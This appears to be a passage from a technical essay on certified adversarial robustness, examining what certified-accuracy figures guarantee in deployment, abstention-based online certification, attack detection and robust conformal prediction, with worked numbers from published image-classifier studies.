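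A wrong label can only change whether its own input counts as a certified success. If a share η of test labels is wrong, measured certified accuracy therefore differs from the correct figure for the same inputs by at most η. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that about 6% of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong, compared with about 0.5% of CIFAR-10's test labels. On ImageNet, label errors could shift a certified accuracy of 49% by more than the sampling margin of 4.4 points. Most label errors probably make a network look worse than it is, since a good network often gives the right answer when the label is wrong.

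Deployed systems receive inputs without labels. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress that a certified prediction can be wrong and that an input an attacker has already altered can receive a certificate. In their view, academic results describe security only because the experimenters know the true class. This is an objection to treating a certificate as proof that a single answer is safe. If the test labels are right, it does not undermine a bound on the failure rate, because the bound already counts certified wrong answers as failures.

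The threat model is a more serious limitation. Cullen and colleagues note that the usual distance limits do not cover some changes, such as rotation. Li and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks with six methods the networks had not been trained against, including larger perturbations and changes of colour. The network with 70.7% accuracy under the expected attack averaged 35.8% under these six.

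In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) tested an MNIST defence that nobody had broken within its own threat model. They let the attacker change any background pixels by any amount, as long as the digit stayed readable, and accuracy fell to 0%. Even drawing random lines across the image caused an error after a median of six tries.

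If at most a fraction κ of attacks fall outside the threat model, the failure rate among attacked inputs is at most $R_{\text{cert}} + \kappa$, even if all the attacks outside it succeed. The test set contains no information about κ. Estimating κ requires knowledge of the attackers, who may change their methods once they learn which ones fail.

### When the attacker picks the input

Certified risk is an average over randomly drawn inputs. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the usual robustness score is likewise "an expectation over the data distribution, not a worst case guarantee". The attacker in these definitions receives a random input and may only perturb it, but real attackers often choose their own starting input. Spammers compose images from scratch, and people who post banned pictures can try many different ones.

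If an attacker can freely choose which inputs to submit, the adversarial risk averaged over the population does not bound the failure rate among attacked inputs. Any classifier with non-zero adversarial risk fails on at least one input, and an attacker who finds that input can submit it every time. The failure rate is then 100%, whether the adversarial risk is 30% or one in a million.

A smaller adversarial risk $R_{\text{adv}}$ makes an attacker's search longer. An attacker who can test random inputs privately finds a vulnerable one within k tries with probability $1-(1-R_{\text{adv}})^k$. For the MNIST network of Tjeng and colleagues, which has an exact adversarial error of 4.38%, 67 tries give a 95% chance of success. For the CIFAR-10 network at the start of this section, whose adversarial error is at least 27.4%, ten tries are enough for the same chance. Attackers can also do better than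 random search. Gilmer and colleagues cite experiments on an artificial data set in which an attacker reliably found errors even though the test error was below one in 100 million.

Sometimes an attacker can simply submit ordinary, unperturbed inputs and hope for a mistake, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Many defences make this attack easier because they raise the error rate on ordinary inputs. The standard CIFAR-10 network certified at ε = 8/255 in the 2026 competition misclassifies 42.8% of unaltered images.

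A bound still holds if the attacker's choice of starting inputs is limited. Suppose the attacker can make no starting input more than γ times as likely as it is in the deployment distribution. The total probability of the vulnerable inputs then grows by at most a factor of γ, so the failure rate is at most $\gamma R_{\text{adv}}$, which is at most $\gamma R_{\text{cert}}$. For example, an attacker who sees ten random inputs and attacks the most vulnerable one has γ = 10, so a certified risk of 2% gives a bound of 20%. If the certified risk is 50%, the bound reaches 100% at γ = 2. The same inequality applies to natural shifts in the input distribution that make no input more than γ times as likely.

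The assumption that inputs are drawn at random is reasonable when an attacker tampers with every input, for instance by interfering with a camera's data link. It fits poorly when someone tries to get past a face scanner. That attacker cannot choose freely among faces, but their own face is not a random draw, so security against them depends on whether the network is robust at that face.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, disagreed with the others about how much weight ordinary test error deserves in a security evaluation. He argued that researchers should approximate deployment conditions, including how often attackers are present and how easily they can find and repeat an error. Average test error would then be useful for comparing classifiers, even where it does not bound the success of a determined attacker.

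### From a failure rate to a number of failures

Most systems receive both attacked and ordinary inputs. If a share π of inputs is under attack, and chance picks which ones, the overall failure rate is at most

$$(1-\pi)\,R_{\text{clean}} + \pi\,R_{\text{cert}}.$$

The CIFAR-10 network certified at ε = 2/255 has a clean error of 16.46%. If 1,000 of a million inputs were attacked, it would misclassify about 164,000 ordinary inputs and at most about 340 attacked ones. An undefended network with a clean error of 5% would misclassify about 50,000 ordinary inputs, plus all 1,000 attacked ones if every attack succeeded. When all mistakes count equally, the certified network is better only if attackers target more than about 15% of inputs. If a mistake under attack counts a hundred times as much as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 0.2%.

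Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison in which one defence beats an undefended network only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. Another defence is more robust than the undefended network but is not the best choice at any rate of attack.

When failures are rare but serious, the chance of even one may matter more than the rate. If each of N attacked inputs fails independently with probability r, the chance of at least one failure is $1-(1-r)^N$. At r = 34%, that chance is 98% for ten inputs. To keep it to at most 5% for 1,000 inputs, r must be at most about 0.005%, or one in 20,000. Failures in use often come in bursts, so they may not be independent. Even then, the chance of at least one is never more than Nr, so r = 0.005% is still low enough.

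A test needs many inputs and almost no failures to demonstrate such a low rate. If all n independent test inputs succeed, the 95% upper limit on the risk is the r that solves $(1-r)^n = 0.05$, which is close to 3/n. With one failure, the limit is about 4.7/n. The last column of the table is based on the 110 seconds that Cohen and colleagues needed to certify an ImageNet image.

| Risk to demonstrate | Inputs needed with no failures | Inputs needed with one failure | Time to certify with no failures |
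|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 9 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 4 days |
| 0.005% | 60,000 | 95,000 | 11 weeks |
| 0.0001% | 3 million | 4.7 million | 10 years |

If a model were certified correct on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the 95% upper confidence limit on its certified risk in the population would still be 0.03%, assuming the images were drawn independently from that population. If the inputs were clustered, the limit could be much higher.

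Current networks score far below this. Zargarbashi and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 56.1% on ImageNet for a smoothed network at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.14, and cite 41.2% for the best network with deterministic certificates at the same radius. The smoothed network's certified risk of 43.9% is almost 9,000 times the 0.005% target. Even the MNIST network that Mao and colleagues trained with interval bounds has a certified risk of 1.74%, so it would fail on about one in 57 test inputs. For now, larger test sets would only confirm that certified risk is too high to support claims about rare failures.

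### Stating the distribution in advance

Reliability engineers have long described a system's expected use with an operational profile, which gives the probability of each kind of input. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, apply this to neural networks. They divide the input space into small cells and estimate two quantities for each cell i: the probability $w_i$ that an input in use falls there, and the probability $\lambda_i$ that the network misclassifies an input from that cell. The probability of misclassification per input is then

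$$\sum_i w_i\,\lambda_i,$$

and their method attaches a confidence level to the estimate. This is the same weighted sum as for the roadside camera, with small regions in place of classes. It makes the assumed distribution explicit, so engineers can replace the weights when the system's use changes.

The difficulty is the number of cells. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and splitting the range of each in half would give $2^{3072}$ cells. Nearly all of them would contain no data, so the weights have to come from a statistical model of the images, and the model's errors carry over to the final estimate.

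*Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021), a companion paper from the same group, argues that testers should look for adversarial examples that the system is fairly likely to meet, because otherwise they may spend their budget on inputs that almost never occur. This makes sense for accidental disturbances such as sensor noise, but it could be misleading against an attacker, who can submit a naturally rare input as often as desired.

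For language models, *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* declares two distributions, one for the examples and one for random perturbations of them. Each certified example must succeed on at least a share 1 − φ of its perturbations. If s of m independent examples have certificates, then with probability at least 1 − ψ the success rate over both distributions is at least

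$$(1-\varphi)\max\left\{0,\ \frac{s}{m}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\psi)}{2m}}\right\}.$$

With 450 certificates among 500 examples and φ = ψ = 0.05, the guaranteed success rate is 79.7%. Most of the reduction from 90% comes from the sampling margin of 6.1 points. The guarantee does not cover prompts that an attacker writes, because these come from neither distribution.

Certificates also exist for worst-case changes to text. Zargarbashi and colleagues certify a language model that sorts news articles into four topics, using a data set with 7,600 test articles. Certified accuracy falls from 84.7% when an attacker may edit one token (a word or part of a word) to 60.3% for three edits and 14.5% for five. These percentages estimate the model's robustness on articles like those in the data set. A news site with other topics or longer articles would need to run the certification on a sample of its own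 articles.

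## Certifying inputs as they arrive

A company could try to avoid forecasts by running the certifier on every input as it arrives. The system would accept a prediction only if it is certified, and otherwise abstain and pass the input to a person or another fallback. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, call this online certification, as opposed to offline certification on a test set. They see its advantage as a concrete guarantee for each input "instead of just statistical expectations over a distribution".

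Online certification limits what an attacker can achieve, but the share of inputs that get a wrong answer and the share that get any answer are still averages over a population.

### What the certificate shows

Let x be the original input and z the input that the system receives after an attacker has moved x by at most ε. A certificate at z proves that the prediction f is constant throughout $B_\epsilon(z)$. That set contains x, so f(x) = f(z), and the attacker has not changed the prediction. If the permitted changes are not symmetric, the certifier has to check the reverse changes. For example, Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that when an attacker may insert words, the certifier must consider deletions from the received text.

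The proof does not use the true label y. Wong and Kolter (2017) proposed an early version of this check in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. It flags every adversarial example within the distance limit, but they note that on an unflagged input the network "could still be predicting the wrong class".

Certificates for wrong labels are common. Zargarbashi and colleagues ran randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5 on 2,048 ImageNet images. At radius 0.5, 54.65% of the images received a certificate, but only 47.62% received one for the right label, so about one certificate in eight was for a wrong label. At radius 0.25, the proportion was about one in six.

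### How often accepted answers are wrong

Suppose the system accepts a wrong answer at z, so that f(z) ≠ y and C(z) = 1. Since f(x) = f(z), the classifier was already wrong on the unperturbed input. Therefore, whatever the attacker does within the threat model,

$$P[\,f(z)\neq y \text{ and } C(z)=1\,] \;\le\; P[\,f(x)\neq y\,] = R_{\text{clean}}.$$

With smoothing, the bound rises by at most α to allow for false certificates.

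Abstaining gives a better guarantee than always answering. The σ = 0.25 classifier of Cohen and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. Its certificates guarantee that attacks of size 0.5 cause errors on at most 51% of the test images if it always answers, and on at most 33% if it can abstain.

However, the 33% comes from the same 500 images, and its one-sided 95% upper limit for the population is about 37%. It also depends on all the same premises about deployment. Lorenz and colleagues argue that with online certification, a shift in the data can no longer create a false sense of security. This holds for robustness but not for correctness. If fog doubles the clean error, the system may accept many more wrong answers, each with a valid certificate.

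Clean risk is much easier to estimate than certified risk because it requires labels but no certificates. A quick prediction rule from Cohen and colleagues uses 100 noisy copies of each image and takes 0.15 seconds per image. At that speed, processing all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take about two hours, compared with nine weeks for certification. The rule abstains on 12% of ordinary images, and an analyst can count these abstentions as errors to be safe.

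### Why correct acceptance needs twice the radius

An attacker who cannot cause a wrong answer may still be able to cause an abstention. Suppose some point x″ within 2ε of x gets a different prediction from x. The point halfway between them is within ε of both, so the attacker can submit it. The received input then has two different predictions within ε of it, so no sound certifier can certify it. The attacker can therefore force an abstention at every input that is not robust at 2ε.

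For many certifiers, a certificate at 2ε is also enough to guarantee acceptance. Let ρ(x) be the certified radius at x, and suppose that it shrinks by at most the distance moved:

$$\rho(z) \ge \rho(x) - \|z-x\|.$$

If the classifier is right at x and ρ(x) ≥ 2ε, then ρ(z) ≥ ε after any allowed move from x to z, so the system accepts z with the right label. The share of inputs that the system is guaranteed to accept with the right label is therefore at least the certified accuracy at radius 2ε.

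Complete certifiers satisfy this inequality because a ball of radius ρ(x) − ‖z − x‖ around z lies inside the ball of radius ρ(x) around x. Certificates based on a Lipschitz constant L also satisfy it. Their radius is the margin between classes divided by L, and moving the input a distance d lowers that margin by at most Ld. For smoothing, Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ changes by at most d/σ over a distance d, so the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ changes by at most d. Because the certifier estimates p from noisy copies, reliable acceptance needs a radius slightly larger than 2ε, by about 0.01 to 0.03 with 100,000 copies.

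In the headline ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues, the certified accuracies of 49% at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1.0 come from different classifiers, with σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.50 respectively. The two figures therefore don't show that a single system facing attacks of size 0.5 would correctly accept 49% of images without an attack and at least 37% under attack.

The σ = 0.25 classifier cannot certify any image beyond a radius of about 0.95. After a move of 0.5, even an image at this maximum is guaranteed a radius of only 0.45, so these certificates do not guarantee that the system will correctly accept any image under attack. The σ = 0.50 classifier guarantees correct acceptance of at least 37% of images under attack, but its clean accuracy is 57%, so it could wrongly accept up to 43% of images. The σ = 1.00 classifier, with a clean accuracy of 44%, correctly accepts 38% of images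 without an attack and at least 33% under attack.

### Choosing the radius to require

A system can require a different radius from the one the attacker can use. The results of Zargarbashi and colleagues show the trade-off for one network with σ = 0.5 and attacks of size 0.25. All percentages are of the 2,048 images, and the figures for attacked images ignore the small effect of sampling noise.

| Required radius | Right and accepted, no attack | Wrong and accepted, no attack | Right and accepted, any attack | Wrong and accepted, any attack |
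|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 18.8% | at least 53.6% | at most 46.4% |
| 0.25 | 53.6% | 11.3% | at least 47.6% | at most 18.8% |
| 0.5 | 47.6% | 7.0% | at least 41.1% | at most 11.3% |

The limits on wrong answers in the last two rows are much lower than the clean-risk bound of 40%, because a wrong label that the system accepts at radius 0.25 must have at least half the votes at the original image. Only 18.8% of images clearly have a wrong label with that much support. On another 21%, no label clearly wins a majority. Apart from borderline cases, an attack of size 0.25 cannot turn these images into accepted errors.

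An attacker can make the accepted answers less reliable by forcing abstentions on right answers and by getting wrong answers accepted that would otherwise fall below the threshold. At a required radius of 0.25, 17% of accepted answers are wrong without an attack, and up to 28% could be wrong under attack.

The fallback also has to handle more inputs. Lorenz and colleagues write the average cost per input as $c_{\text{model}} + a\,c_{\text{fallback}}$, where a is the share of inputs on which the system abstains. At a required radius of 0.25, a is 35% without an attack. An attack can raise it to at most 45%, because the system still accepts the 54.65% of images certified at radius 0.5, whether the predicted labels are right or wrong. If a person takes ten seconds to review each image on which the system abstains, a million inputs would require about 980 hours of work without an attack and up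 to 1,260 hours with one. Planning staffing from these figures again relies on a population average, but a company can monitor the abstention rate in use without labels.

Lorenz and colleagues also show that attackers can prepare such an overload by tampering with the training data. Poisoning 1% of the training data lowered the share of certifiable inputs by up to 95 percentage points when the attacker's trigger was present. Results on ordinary test images changed much less, so someone checking certified accuracy offline could easily miss the problem.

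### Certifiers that break the 2ε rule

Some incomplete certifiers can prove robustness on a large region but fail to prove it on a smaller region inside. Wong and Kolter get fast bounds by replacing the lower side of each ReLU with a straight line. If the ReLU's input lies between l < 0 and u > 0 over the region, the line has slope u/(u − l), so the slope depends on the region.

In a toy network with one input, the margin for the right class is ReLU(x) − x/2 + 0.05. This equals |x|/2 + 0.05, so the prediction is right everywhere. On the interval from −1 to 1, the certifier's linear lower bound on the ReLU has slope 0.5, which gives a lower bound of 0.05 on the margin. The input x = 0 is therefore certified at radius 1. If ε = 0.5 and an attacker moves the input from 0 to 0.25, the certifier must check the interval from −0.25 to 0.75, where the slope is 0.75. The lower bound on the margin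 is then 0.25x + 0.05, which falls to −0.0125 at the left end, so the system abstains even though x = 0 is certified at radius 2ε.

Plain interval bounds are generally looser but do not have this problem, because shrinking the input box never widens the intervals. Complete verifiers with a time limit can break the rule, because they may finish on the original image but time out on the perturbed one. For certifiers that can break the rule, certified accuracy at 2ε does not guarantee correct acceptance under attack.

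### Detecting attacks and classifying through them

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) studies a more lenient goal. A detector succeeds on an input if it classifies the unperturbed version correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies each perturbed version.

Tramèr proves that detection at distance ε is equivalent to classification at distance ε/2, if computing time is unlimited. One can turn a classifier into a detector by rejecting an input z whenever some point within ε/2 of z gets a different label. Suppose z is within ε of the original input x, and the detector accepts a wrong label at z. The midpoint between x and z is within ε/2 of z, so it has the same wrong label. It is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier was not both correct and robust at x for distance ε/2.

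A run-time certifier can carry out this check approximately. If the system requires a certified radius of only ε/2, it accepts and misclassifies at most a share $R_{\text{cert}}$ of inputs, where $R_{\text{cert}}$ is the certified risk at ε/2. To be accepted and classified correctly under attack, an input then needs a certificate at 1.5ε instead of 2ε, provided the radius shrinks by at most the distance the input is moved. The smaller required radius reduces abstentions but weakens the limit on errors.

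Published certified results fit the theorem well. Tramèr compares a CIFAR-10 classifier with 39% certified accuracy at ε = 4/255 to a separate certified detector with 37% at 8/255. Allowing rejection thus roughly doubles the perturbation size at which a given score can be reached, but only because rejecting a perturbed input doesn't count as an error.

The theorem also gives reason to doubt detectors without certificates. Tramèr examined 14 published ones and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. Stronger attacks later broke many of these detectors.

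### Wrong answers with valid certificates

If the attacker moves the input by more than the certified radius, the original x may lie outside the region the certificate covers, and the clean-risk bound then no longer applies.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, showed that classifiers can certify wrong labels for altered images that still look natural. The alterations were large by the usual distance measures but hard for a person to notice. The certificates were still true, since no small change to an altered image would change the label the classifier gave it.

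A large certified radius does not protect against deliberately altered images. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.50, the altered images had an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for natural images. On ImageNet, the altered images had smaller radii than natural ones at two of the three noise levels, but they still received certificates. Raising the required radius removes many ordinary mistakes, as the table above shows, but it may not remove those caused by deliberate alterations.

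### Prediction sets with guaranteed average coverage

Robust conformal prediction gives a guarantee that holds on average over inputs. The system returns a set of labels instead of giving one label or abstaining, and the set is guaranteed to contain the true label for at least, say, 90% of inputs, even under attack.

Ordinary conformal prediction starts with n labelled calibration examples held out from training. Each example gets a score S(x, y), such as one minus the probability that the model gives to the true label. For a 1 − α guarantee, the threshold q is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score. With 999 examples and α = 0.1, it is the 900th smallest. For a new input, the set contains every label with a score of at most q. If the new example is exchangeable with the calibration examples, the score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so the set contains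 that label with probability at least 90%.

An attacker can raise the true label's score above q, which drops the label from the prediction set. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) guards against this with a neural network verifier. For each label, the method computes a lower bound on the score over all of $B_\epsilon(z)$ and includes the label if this bound is at most q. Because x is in $B_\epsilon(z)$, the bound for the true label cannot exceed S(x, y). So if the ordinary set for x contains the true label, the robust set for z does too, and the 90% guarantee carries over. Another version computes worst-case scores for the calibration examples instead, which avoids running the verifier on each new input.

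This makes the sets larger. The next table gives the reported results under a gradient-based attack for the version that runs the verifier on new inputs, with a 90% target.

| Data set | Classes | Ordinary sets: coverage | Average size | Robust sets: coverage | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 87.8% | 1.7 | 98.6% | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 89.0% | 6.7 | 97.1% | 22.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 88.6% | 38.2 | 95.8% | 72.5 |

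These attacks were very small, with an $\ell_2$ size of 0.02 or 0.03, and lowered the ordinary sets' coverage by only one or two points. The robust sets' coverage exceeds the target, which suggests that the worst-case bounds are conservative. A set of all ten CIFAR-10 labels would be equivalent to abstaining.

Methods based on smoothing can handle larger perturbations. The earliest one's guarantee ignored the error from using a limited number of noisy copies. In the experiments of Jeary and colleagues, the corrected version returned every label for every image. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) presents a more efficient method. It checks whether each noisy copy gives a label a good enough score, and includes the label if a large enough share of copies pass. To allow for an attack, it lowers the required share. For example, with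 a noise level of σ = 0.25 and an attack size of 0.25, a required share of 60% falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.6) − 1), or about 23%. One such calculation covers all inputs, and about 150 noisy copies per image are enough for useful sets on CIFAR-10.

In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) apply adversarial attacks to the calibration examples. They find that a suitable calibration attack keeps coverage close to its target over a range of attack strengths at test time.

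The robust guarantees of Jeary and colleagues and of Zargarbashi and Bojchevski still require exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration examples and the new example would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. Only the unperturbed version of the new input has to be exchangeable with the calibration examples, because the bounds already account for the attacker's perturbation. Images from a new hospital would violate exchangeability, and so would an attacker who chooses which image to perturb.

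The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With independent examples and continuous scores, the coverage of ordinary 90% sets has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across calibration sets of 100 examples, and about 0.45 points with the 4,500 that Jeary and colleagues used. The guarantee also does not apply separately to the inputs that receive a single label. If a fifth of inputs received a single label, half of those labels could be wrong without violating 90% coverage overall.
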